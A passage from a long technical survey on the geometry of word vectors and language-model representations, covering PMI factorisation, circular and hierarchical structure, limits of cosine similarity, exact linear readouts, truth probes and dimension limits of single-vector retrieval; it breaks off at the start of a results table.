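The solution also shows that the vectors, which start near zero, grow along one direction at a time, strongest first. A direction half as strong takes about twice as long to learn. On Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. The words nearest the hundredth included "il", "northern", "worker" and "oak", which have no obvious theme. A relation such as past tense to participle is spread over a handful of the strong directions. Adding dimensions makes such a relation clearer at first and then adds noise, so limiting the number of dimensions helps somewhat.

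Everything above concerns fixed word vectors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the factorisation approach to a simplified model of next-word prediction, which is closer to what language models do.

### Months in a circle, animals in a hierarchy

Some concepts, such as the seasons, are not yes-or-no attributes. Suppose the PMI of each season is 2 with itself, 0 with the seasons before and after it, and −2 with the opposite one. Two dimensions are enough to reproduce these values. With winter at (1.41, 0), spring at (0, 1.41), summer at (−1.41, 0) and autumn at (0, −1.41), the dot products are 2, 0 and −2, up to rounding. The seasons lie in order on a circle, although the PMI values describe only pairs.

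Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that if the association between two months depends only on the gap between them, the main directions of the table of associations are waves. This is because each row of the table is the row above shifted by one place. The strongest wave completes one cycle a year, and its cosine and sine are the two coordinates of a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. If association fades exponentially with the gap, the wave with n cycles a year has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ is how long the association lasts, in half-years. With σ = 1, the twice-yearly wave is about half as large as the yearly one. Historical years don't wrap round, so they form an open curve. A few slow waves added together come close to a straight line, which is why a linear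 probe can recover a year or a latitude from a vector.

They compared these predictions with word vectors trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and with hidden states from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. Both showed the circle of months and the curve of years. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main patterns varied slowly across the map in both, as they did in EmbeddingGemma, which compresses a text into one vector. The circle of months remained even when they reset the counts of how often month names occur together to chance level. "Ski" still occurs more with December and "beach" with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the seasonless words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

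"May" is also a verb, so the team left it out when fitting the circle of months in word vectors, though Gemma could use context to place it on the circle. The theory usually gets the overall size of the waves wrong because real tables break one of its assumptions. It is a theory of word vectors that also happens to match language models, and it doesn't explain hierarchies or how context changes a vector.

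*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Choe, Veitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that hierarchies have their own geometry. In the earlier model Gemma-2B, it represents a category as the shape whose corners are the category's members, so mammal, bird, reptile and fish are the corners of a tetrahedron. The vector for a broader concept is at right angles to the step from it to a narrower one. For instance, if animal is (2, 0), mammal (2, 1) and bird (2, −1), the step from animal to mammal is (0, 1), which is at right angles to (2, 0). Moving from mammal to bird therefore doesn't change how strongly a vector counts as an animal.

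Right angles alone are weak evidence, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The match between the concepts' cosines and their distances in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, is more persuasive. That comparison used shuffled vectors as a control.

### What the counts blur

"Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but both occur near "water", "weather" and "too". Their rows in a PMI table are alike in most columns, so their vectors are close together. The rows still differ in columns such as "oven" and "ice", and a probe may find that difference. But the distance between the vectors mostly reflects the contexts the words share, so a search for words like "hot" can easily return "cold".

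Rare names have too few counts to give reliable PMI values. Levy and Goldberg ignored words that occurred fewer than 100 times. With two neighbours on each side, a name that occurs 100 times has 400 pairs. A neighbour that makes up one word in 10,000 should appear among them 0.04 times by chance. One appearance is 25 times the expected number and gives a PMI of 4.6, well above the 3 for "king" and "throne", while no appearance gives minus infinity. A single sentence can therefore decide whether the table shows a strong link or none. Word2vec puts less weight on rare pairs, which limits the effect of such accidents but also means that it learns less from the few facts the text provides.

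A word with several senses gets a single vector, so it can be close to words that are unrelated to each other. Karlgren and Kanerva (2021), in *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, give the example of "glass", which can be close to both "gin" and "silicate". In 1,000 dimensions the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.03 of zero, so an angle of 70 degrees, with a cosine of 0.34, is a clear sign of a connection. Yet two words that are each 70 degrees from "glass" can be up to 140 degrees apart. They also warn that the arithmetic returns a precise score for any pair of words, even pairs such as "dodecahedron" and "chilly", for which it would be better to return no score.

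In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky questioned whether similarity is a distance, showing that people's judgements of it break rules that every distance obeys. A distance is the same in both directions, but 66 of 69 people preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two points that are both near a third cannot be far from each other. Yet Jamaica is like Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was like the Soviet Union because both were communist, while Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common. Similarity also changed with the alternatives. When asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most like Austria, people chose Sweden most often, but when Norway replaced Poland, most chose Hungary.

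Tversky proposed a formula based on features:

similarity of a to b = θ f(shared features) − α f(features only a has) − β f(features only b has).

Here f measures how much a set of features matters. If α is larger than β, a little-known country is more similar to a famous one than the other way round, because the many features that only the famous one has get the smaller weight, β.

These findings rule out a single fixed distance as a model of human similarity, but they don't show that vectors can't represent it. The Jamaica case is no harder for high-dimensional vectors than the gin and silicate case. A cosine between two word vectors is the same in either order, so it can't capture the asymmetry. But a network can apply a different linear map to each word's vector before comparing them, as attention does, and the score then depends on the order.

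### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a fault in cosine similarity itself. Their example is a recommender system that learns a vector for each user and each item and predicts interest from their dot product. The table uses invented numbers to show three versions of a system with one user and two films.

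| Version | User | Film A | Film B | User's scores for A and B | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Films' first coordinate × 3, user's ÷ 3 | (0.67, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Films' second coordinate × 3, user's ÷ 3 | (2, 0.33) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

All three versions make the same predictions, but the films are very similar in one, unrelated in another and nearly opposite in the third. Whether training leads to one version in particular depends on how it penalises large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the predicted scores, every version is equally good. In that case, when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. If the penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, there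 is only one solution, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether its cosines are the best measure of similarity.

Their proofs cover linear models. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but they don't show it. One remedy they suggest is to train on the cosine from the start. Bouhsine (2026) also recommends this in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, and many models for comparing images or sentences already do it.

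Word2vec's training objective depends only on the dot products between word vectors w and neighbour vectors c, so any invertible linear map of the word vectors fits the text equally well if the neighbour vectors undergo a compensating change. Such a map turns a parallelogram into another parallelogram, but it can turn a circle into an ellipse and a right angle into almost any angle. Training from small random values tends to share the scale evenly between the two sets of vectors, which is probably why the circles look round. The order of the months and the parallelogram of king and queen follow from the counts, but exact angles depend partly on how training went. A language model's output step allows the same kind of map, because the softmax receives only the dot products of the last hidden state with the output vectors. Choe and colleagues therefore adjust the space before measuring right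 angles, instead of using the plain dot product.

### Whether models converge on one geometry

Different networks often arrive at similar geometries. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this happens because the networks are approaching the same statistical model of reality. Their argument extends Levy and Goldberg's result. A network that learns to tell real pairs of observations from random ones learns vectors whose dot product equals the pair's PMI, up to a constant. If text and images both record the same events without losing information, their PMI tables are the same, and so are the distances between their vectors.

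To test this, they took pictures with captions, found each picture's nearest neighbours in an image model and each caption's in a language model, and measured how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. The overlap was larger for better language models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1. They acknowledged that the assumption that no information is lost is unrealistic, since a caption leaves out most of a picture and a picture can't show most of what a text states.

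Gröger, Wen and Brbić narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They found that larger networks get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the agreement in overall shape between image and language models disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Karlgren and Kanerva had expected something similar in 2021. They thought that the vectors for boats would match across two languages, as would those for trees, but saw no reason for boats and trees to be in the same position relative to each other.

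Critics accept much of the agreement between models but dispute its cause. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) draws on the philosophy of mind to argue that this agreement can't by itself support strong conclusions about reality. The work on months supplies a simpler explanation, because it derives the circle from counts that any model trained on the same text would share.

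The two explanations are compatible for months, since December and skiing appear together in text because people ski in winter. Where text and the world differ, the geometry follows the text. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles describe them, even though years are evenly spaced in time. Gemma 2 2B puts 1735, 1835 and 1935 closer together than their dates justify because it processes numbers one digit at a time.

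The picture and caption test is better evidence for a shared reality, because the two models learned from different kinds of data. But people chose what to photograph and what to write, and the overlap was small. On present evidence, agreement among several language models about an entity is weak confirmation, because they probably learned from many of the same pages and share the same gaps.

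## Reading a property of an entity from its vector

The simplest way a network can use a vector is to read one property from it with a weighted sum. This works even with the invented PMI values for king, queen, man and woman. The "throne" column contains 3 for the two royal words and −1 for the other two, so adding 1 and dividing by 4 gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, the truth values of "is royal". Adding 2 to the "beard" column and dividing by 4 gives the truth values of "is male".

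According to the linear representation hypothesis, trained networks store many properties as directions in the vector space. A probe reads a property by taking the dot product of a vector with that property's direction. In a technique called steering, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to a hidden state and checks whether the output changes as if the property had changed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the idea from neural networks of the 1980s, through the word analogies of 2013, to recent work on directions for "factuality" and "honesty" in large language models.

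The hypothesis doesn't specify how accurate the weighted sum has to be. In the earlier example of Obama, Merkel, Einstein and the chair, "is a politician" was linearly separable, because a weighted sum and a threshold classified all four correctly. But it had no exact readout, meaning that no weighted sum equaled exactly 1 for the politicians and 0 for the others.

### Four people and two predicates

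*Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* (Quigley, 2026) works out when exact readouts exist. Suppose V people each have a vector of d numbers, and these vectors are the columns of a table with d rows and V columns. A linear readout applies the same weights to every column, so its outputs are a weighted sum of the rows. A predicate therefore has an exact linear readout only if its row of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for each person it is true of, is a weighted sum of the table's rows.

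For a whole list of predicates, the table must produce every truth row. It must also produce a row of 1s, because Quigley's readouts return a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for true and (0, 1) for false, so the row of second numbers is 1 minus the row of first numbers. The smallest d is therefore the rank of the truth rows together with the row of 1s, which is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any that are weighted sums of the rest. An affine readout adds the constant itself, so it needs one dimension fewer.

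Quigley's example has four people and two predicates.

| Person | Writes | Is published | Smallest exact vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) are independent, so the rank is 3 and affine readouts need two dimensions. In any two-dimensional solution, the two readouts determine a person's position. Moving from person 2 to person 1 changes "is published" from 0 to 1 without changing "writes", and so does moving from person 4 to person 3. The two moves must therefore be the same vector, so the four people form a parallelogram.

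No affine readout can compute "is person 1" exactly, because the four people's vectors form a parallelogram. The readout would have to rise by 1 from person 2 to person 1 and stay the same from person 4 to person 3, but those two steps are the same vector, so any affine readout changes by the same amount on both. The same argument rules out an exact readout for "is king" when king, queen, man and woman form a parallelogram. Quigley points out that this explains only why an exact geometry must contain parallelograms, and that the approximate ones in real word vectors come from word counts.

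"Is person 1" is the same predicate as "writes and is published", so a network could still compute it by reading the two properties and multiplying the results. The main advantage of exact readouts is that logical operations work on their outputs without adjustment, and adding the outputs over a group gives a correct count. With approximate readouts, the errors accumulate. If a readout for "is a politician" gave 0.1 instead of 0 to each of 1,000 people who are not politicians, their total would be 100 instead of 0.

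The number of dimensions needed to read properties exactly depends heavily on which properties they are. Twenty yes-or-no properties can distinguish 1,048,576 entities, one for each combination, and 20 dimensions are enough to read all twenty exactly. Adding a property for each entity that is true only of that entity raises the minimum to 1,048,575. A Qwen2.5-7B vector has 3,584 dimensions, so exact affine readouts could identify at most 3,585 people.

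Thresholds greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed. If a million people are spaced evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so two dimensions are enough. But the scores of the right person and their neighbours differ by only about 2 parts in 100 billion, a difference far too small to represent in 16-bit numbers. Search systems that have to pick out many different sets of items face a similar trade-off between dimensions and precision.

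### Exact readouts for relations

Reading a relation such as "is older than" involves two vectors, one for each person. The natural extension of a linear readout is a bilinear one, which multiplies every coordinate of the first vector by every coordinate of the second and takes a weighted sum of the products. Quigley proves that a bilinear readout can recover identity ("is the same person as") exactly only if the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no person's vector is a weighted sum of the others'.

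If person 4's vector were a weighted sum of the vectors of persons 1, 2 and 3, the score for person 4 paired with person 4 would be the same weighted sum of the scores for persons 1, 2 and 3 paired with person 4. Those scores are all 0, so the result would be 0 when it should be 1.

A strict order such as "is older than", in which no two people are the same age, also needs independent vectors. Suppose some weighted sum of everyone's vectors is zero. Then the same weighted sum of their scores against any one person is also zero. Only the oldest person is older than the second oldest, so the weighted sum of scores against the second oldest equals the oldest person's weight, which must therefore be zero. The weighted sum of scores against the third oldest then equals the second oldest person's weight, which must also be zero, and so on until only the youngest person's weight is left. That weight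 must be zero too, because otherwise the youngest person's vector would be zero and nobody could score 1 for being older than them.

Representing "is older than" among V people takes V dimensions if the readout must be exactly 1 or 0. One number per person, the date of birth, is enough to decide who is older. The sign of the difference between two dates shows it, but the difference itself is a number of years. Some relations need few dimensions even when the readout must be exact. If everyone has one of ten nationalities, "has the same nationality as" needs only ten dimensions, however many people there are.

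Quigley's experiments cover only one-place predicates, but the theorem implies that a bilinear readout of 300-dimensional word vectors can't represent identity exactly for more than 300 words.

### What GloVe and word2vec contain

Quigley tested 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors on two lists of predicates. The first comes from the McRae feature norms, in which people listed the features of everyday concepts. A predicate counted as true of a word if at least five participants had named it for that word. Dropping features that held for too few or too many words left 76 predicates. The second list uses WordNet categories, such as "city" or "activity", for nouns with a single meaning.

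The table gives two errors, the first for the best readout fitted to all the words and the second for words left out of the fitting. Both are scaled so that 0 means an exact readout and 1 means the readout does no better than giving every word the same number.

| Predicates | Vectors | Words | Number of predicates | Dimensions needed | Median AUC | Separable predicates | Median error, all words | Median error, unseen words |
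|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | GloVe | 532 | 76 | 76 | 0.95 | 76 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| McRae | word2vec | 531 | 76 | 76 | 0.96 | 76 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| WordNet | GloVe | 6,271 | 171 | 165 | 0.95 | 159 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| WordNet | word2vec | 5,257 | 143 | 138 | 0.96 | 136 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen word for which the predicate is true scores higher than a randomly chosen word for which it is false. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The median AUC was about 0.95 on words the probe had not seen. By this standard, a simple operation can read a great deal from the vectors.

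No predicate, however, had an exact linear or affine readout in either set of vectors, although 300 dimensions were more than enough in every case. The smallest error for any predicate was 0.25. Random vectors would have an expected error of about 0.66 for the 532 McRae words, so training on text had moved the vectors closer to the right structure.

Separability is a weak test when there are few words. Every McRae predicate was separable, but they were also all separable with random vectors, because almost any split of 532 points in 300 dimensions has a dividing plane. The WordNet results are more informative. GloVe separated 159 of 171 predicates, compared with 87 for random vectors, and word2vec separated 136 of 143, compared with 80. The separable predicates included "city" and "municipality", while "action", "activity" and "content" were among those that were not separable.

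The errors on unseen words imply that the readouts explain only about 14% to 28% of the variation in truth values. The AUC can still be high, because a readout can rank nearly every bird above nearly every other thing while giving most birds a score of 0.3. "Musical instrument" was the only predicate with an error below 0.5. On the McRae list, categories were easier to predict than attributes, and colour and size were the hardest. Some of the errors may come from the norms, because a feature counted as false in the norms if fewer than five people mentioned it.

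Quigley then trained new vectors to keep the information in the original ones while also making the predicates exactly readable. When training counted only the predicates, the errors fell to zero, to within rounding, at every tested size that met the theoretical minimum. Those sizes started at 80 dimensions for the McRae words and, for WordNet, at 200 with GloVe and 160 with word2vec. At 300 dimensions, vectors with exactly readable predicates could keep 98 to 99% of the variance of the original vectors on the McRae list and 80 to 83% on WordNet.

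Lack of space therefore can't explain why the original vectors have no exact readouts. But the training used the truth values of every word, and vectors with enough coordinates can simply store them. So the result doesn't show that the new vectors would give correct answers for a word missing from training, or that a model could learn such vectors from text alone.

*Towards A Model Theory for Distributed Representations* (Guha, 2015) takes a logical approach. It treats terms as points and counts a relation as true of two terms if the vector from one to the other points in the relation's direction. Guha noticed that such a system could get every fact right while placing very dissimilar things next to each other, so he added a preference for putting similar things close together. Quigley's experiment suggests that one set of vectors can largely meet both requirements, truth and similarity.

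### What a nonlinear reader can do

Quigley acknowledges that the theorems don't limit every decoder, because an unrestricted one can still look up any predicate as long as all the vectors differ. In the example of the four people, a single ReLU is enough. With x for "writes" and y for "is published", ReLU(x + y − 1) gives 1 for person 1 and 0 for the others. A language model has many thousands of such units, and the neuron that Yona and colleagues found for Obama seems to do a similar job.

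The theorems therefore apply to linear and bilinear readouts, not to the whole model. The last step of a language model is linear, but it only has to give the right token the highest score, which doesn't require exact values. It is still an open question whether the earlier layers carry out the exact logical operations that Quigley describes.

Nonlinear probes still have trouble with unseen words. Quigley trained a network with 64 hidden units on the same vectors. Its median error on the WordNet predicates was about 0.75, and it ranked words no better than the linear probe did. A lookup table can store the answer for every known entity, but it doesn't help with a new one unless the vectors place that entity near others that share the property.

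### Truth probes and the wording of a statement

Hidden states change with context, so researchers can also use them to test whole claims about an entity. A truth probe takes the hidden state at the end of a statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and estimates whether the statement is true. Lampinen and colleagues cite one explanation, that a direction for truth might exist because true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones.

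Earlier researchers had found that truth probes trained on one dataset often failed on another, but the probes may have been at fault. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a new probe for each version of a dataset, so that a poor result would mean the hidden states no longer separated true from false. They tested ten models on four datasets, altering the statements with typos, extra punctuation, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and Yoda's inverted word order. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to the text.

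For Llama 3.1 8B on the simplest dataset, which contains short statements about topics such as cities and animals, the AUC was at least 0.96 with the original wording. It fell as perplexity rose, with a standardised slope of −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.46 for a small neural network, where 0 means no decline. The model's own probability that the statement was true fell faster, with a slope of −0.64. The AUC also fell on the other datasets, which cover exam questions, science questions and common misconceptions. With the neural-network probe, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was the least robust, with a slope of −1.53, and Gemma 3 4B was the most robust, at −0.07.

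Negating the statements had no effect on the neural-network probes, so the failures on negated statements in earlier work probably came from the probes themselves. Translating the statements made them much harder to classify without raising perplexity. Statements about sociology and marketing remained fairly easy to classify after these changes, but those about world history did not, and topic familiarity didn't explain the difference.

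These results suggest that a readout often fails outside the training data, even when researchers fit a new probe. But heavy typos can remove information from a statement and machine translation can change its meaning, so worse text may explain some of the decline. More natural changes, such as unusual paraphrases, are harder to test because they are difficult to generate automatically without altering the meaning.

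Other studies question whether there is one direction for truth. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that probes could detect a model's errors but generalized only between tasks that needed similar skills. Servedio and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier successes often relied on unrealistic artificial statements. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling knowledge. Some false answers produce hidden states that largely overlap with those of correct answers, and standard detectors miss these false answers.

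### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a direction keeps its meaning throughout a single conversation. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the answer to tell factual answers from false ones. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and to answer accordingly. After a few exchanges, false answers lay further along the probe's "factual" direction than true ones.

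The probe might have been detecting which answer was expected instead of which was true. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training, so it had to find a direction that classified answers correctly in both ordinary and opposite-day examples. They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

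The new direction still worked for general questions, but it reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's answers changed in the same way, as measured by the percentage that were correct.

| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After "opposite day" | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
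| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is the clearer of the two because people can dispute which answers about a model's consciousness are correct. In another test, the model argued both sides of whether it was conscious, and the scores swung back and forth with the role. Science fiction stories on similar themes had a much weaker effect. The researchers think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, which doesn't require any lasting change in what it has learned.

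Steering was unreliable too. Pushing hidden states along a direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the chakras questions when they came first, but less likely after the chakras conversation. The effect on the consciousness questions was about the same in both cases. A direction can therefore influence the output, which shows that the model uses it, and still have the opposite effect in another context.

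The reversal was clear in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, but the 4-billion version changed little. The 4-billion version was also the most robust model in Haller and colleagues' test. Small models may be worse at taking account of a conversation. The study covered only a few conversations. Its main probe read hidden states after the answer was in place, so the study can't show that the factuality direction caused the answers.

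### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested in *Inside-Out* whether models contain facts they fail to express. They put about 1,700 questions to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, asking who a person is married to, who makes a product, who wrote a book or which record label a musician is on. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had a language model mark each answer right or wrong.

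The researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. Some scores came from the model's output, such as its probability of writing the answer or of calling it true when asked. Another came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had read the question and the answer. They trained the probe on separate questions.

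One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. These are Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

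The two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. Ranking by the model's probability of writing each answer puts the right answer first in three of these pairs, and ranking by the probe's score does so in all eight. Across all the questions, the probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score based on the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama.

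On 7.2% of the questions, the model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the list whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%. Perfect selection from the sampled answers alone would have reached 44.3%, so the probe also failed to select many right answers that the model did produce. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed some of those answers without knowing them.

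The study shows that information can be present and linearly readable without the model using it when it writes. It is weaker evidence about the entity's own vector, because the probe was applied to a hidden state that already combined the question with a proposed answer. It therefore tested whether the network could recognise the answer "Volvo Buses", not whether the vector at "Volvo B58" contained it.

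*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) argues that much "hidden knowledge" is visible in a model's output scores. The small model Qwen3-0.6B was given 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions did, and the model answered yes every time. A linear probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUC of 0.887. This difference ranked the conclusions well but was always on the "YES" side of the threshold, and subtracting one constant from it, fitted on other problems, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage in AUC was 0.076 in this model and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

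Part of the probe's success came from how plausible a conclusion sounded, since a probe could still reach 0.817 when the model saw no premises. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did.

Adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of the answers to a question unchanged, so a badly placed threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result. The surface features should also matter less in that study, since the answers were short names of the same kind. The two studies tested different tasks, and both used small models, so it is unclear how large the gap is in the best current systems.

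*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites Calderon et al. (2026), who found that frontier models are limited more by recalling facts than by storing them. It uses a test that needs no probe. The researchers give the model only the first token of the right answer and check whether it can complete the answer. They compare this with giving it equally likely first tokens of wrong answers of the same type.

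Reading hidden states may also be useful when nobody has written the fact down. Central Banking's *AI models 'know more than they say'* reports on a Bank of England paper that used hidden states to obtain information a model may be unable to state, such as the proportion of mortgages in arrears in Orange County, California. A probe that predicts this figure well may be estimating it from related facts reflected in the hidden state, such as the county's incomes and house prices, so its accuracy need not mean that the model has stored the figure.

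A model can also have the facts and fail to combine them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked a Claude model, on a low setting, to choose between two candidates, and separately asked it for the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. The model answered both separate questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors, while not knowing either fact accounted for at most 5.5%.

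## Selecting the right set of items with one vector

A search engine has to pick the few items in a large collection that match each query. Many modern systems do this with a single-vector model, in which a network turns each document into one vector in advance. When a query arrives, a query encoder (often the same network) turns it into a vector with the same number of dimensions, and the system returns the documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with it. Nearly all such models scale their vectors to length 1, so these are the documents at the smallest angles to the query.

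Suppose a collection has 46 documents and every query has two right answers, which may be any two of the documents. There are then 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs to cover. Two-dimensional vectors put the documents on a circle, where the two nearest to a query are always next to each other, so only 46 pairs can be the top two results. Three-dimensional vectors put the documents on a sphere, where a pair can be the top two only if some circle drawn on the sphere encloses those two points and no others. This is possible for at most 3 × 46 − 6 = 132 pairs. In four dimensions, the documents can be arranged so that any pair can be the top two, however many documents there are.

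### Sign rank and margin

The general rule depends on the sign rank of a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, where +1 marks a right answer and −1 a wrong one. The sign rank is the smallest rank of any table of numbers with the same pattern of signs. A table of dot products between vectors of d numbers has a rank of at most d, so the sign rank is also the smallest dimension in which every right document can score above 0 and every wrong one below 0. An exact readout has to reproduce the truth values themselves, which usually takes far more dimensions. Ranking the right documents above the wrong ones lets each query have its own threshold, which can reduce the number of dimensions needed to one below the sign rank, but no further.

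If every query has at most k right answers, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1 for any number of documents. Alon, Frankl and Rödl proved this in 1985, and Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, explain the construction. For k = 2, number the documents and give document t the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). Its dot product with a query vector is then a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the query's five numbers. A query that should retrieve documents 2 and 5 out of six can use

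P(t) = −(t − 1.5)(t − 2.5)(t − 4.5)(t − 5.5).

P is 2.19 at documents 2 and 5, the two right answers, −2.81 at 3 and 4, and −11.81 at 1 and 6. The polynomial only has to cross zero on either side of each right answer, which takes at most four crossings. A degree-four polynomial can cross zero four times, and it has five coefficients.

The weakness of this arrangement is its small margin. When the vectors are scaled to length 1, document 5 exceeds the threshold by only 0.00002. Spacing the documents evenly between −1 and 1 helps, but for 50,000 documents the construction guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻²⁰, which is smaller than the rounding errors of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic (around 10⁻¹⁶).

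Search systems round their numbers to save memory, so the top result needs a clear lead over the second. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli et al., 2026) shows that the top result is certain to stay first after rounding only if this lead exceeds twice the largest rounding error. In the paper's tests, rounding changed the top result for 14 to 46% of queries, even in models that kept their classification accuracy.

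A margin costs dimensions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove it by considering two queries with different right answers. Some document i is right only for the first query, and some document j only for the second. With a margin of g, the first query must score i above j by at least g, and the second must score j above i by at least g. This forces the two query vectors to be at least g apart. Only a limited number of points can keep that distance on a sphere, so with n documents and d dimensions

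number of possible sets of k documents ≤ (1 + 2/g)^d.

With a margin of 0.2, each extra dimension multiplies the limit on the number of selectable sets by 11. Making all 1.25 billion pairs of 50,000 documents selectable therefore takes at least 9 dimensions. Doing the same for every set of 1,000 documents out of a billion takes at least 6,177, more than the 4,096 or so in the largest research models. By the same formula, five dimensions can't give 50,000 documents a margin above about 0.03, however they are arranged.

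The margin is largest when each document has its own dimension and each query points midway between its two right answers. The right answers then score 0.71 and all others 0. With k right answers per query, this margin is 1/√k, which Bangachev and colleagues show is about the best possible. They also prove that a dimension proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin of this order with n documents. For k = 2, k log(n/k) is about 20 for 50,000 documents and 40 for a billion, before multiplying by the constant. A collection 20,000 times larger therefore needs only about twice as many dimensions.

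Documents don't need separate dimensions because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Suppose 50,000 documents received random directions in 1,024 dimensions, and each query again pointed midway between its two right answers. Standard probability bounds imply that the right documents would almost certainly rank first for all 1.25 billion pairs, scoring above 0.6 while the others scored below 0.3.

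### Plain questions about who likes what

Weller and colleagues first tested the limit without any text. They gave each document and query its own vector and adjusted the vectors directly until, for every pair of documents, one query ranked that pair above all the others. They then added documents until the vectors, though fitted to the test itself, could no longer put every pair first for its query. The method worked for up to 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 36 in 10, 120 in 20 and 626 in 45. They fitted a curve to these results and extrapolated limits of 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, which are too few for searching the web.

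They then built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Each question has two right answers, and together the questions cover nearly all possible pairs among 46 of the people. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles. In the table, recall@2 is the share of the right answers that appear in the first two results, and recall@100 is the share that appear in the first hundred. BM25 is an older method that matches keywords.

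| Model | Type | Recall@2, 46 profiles | Recall@2, 50,000 profiles | Recall@100, 50,000 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
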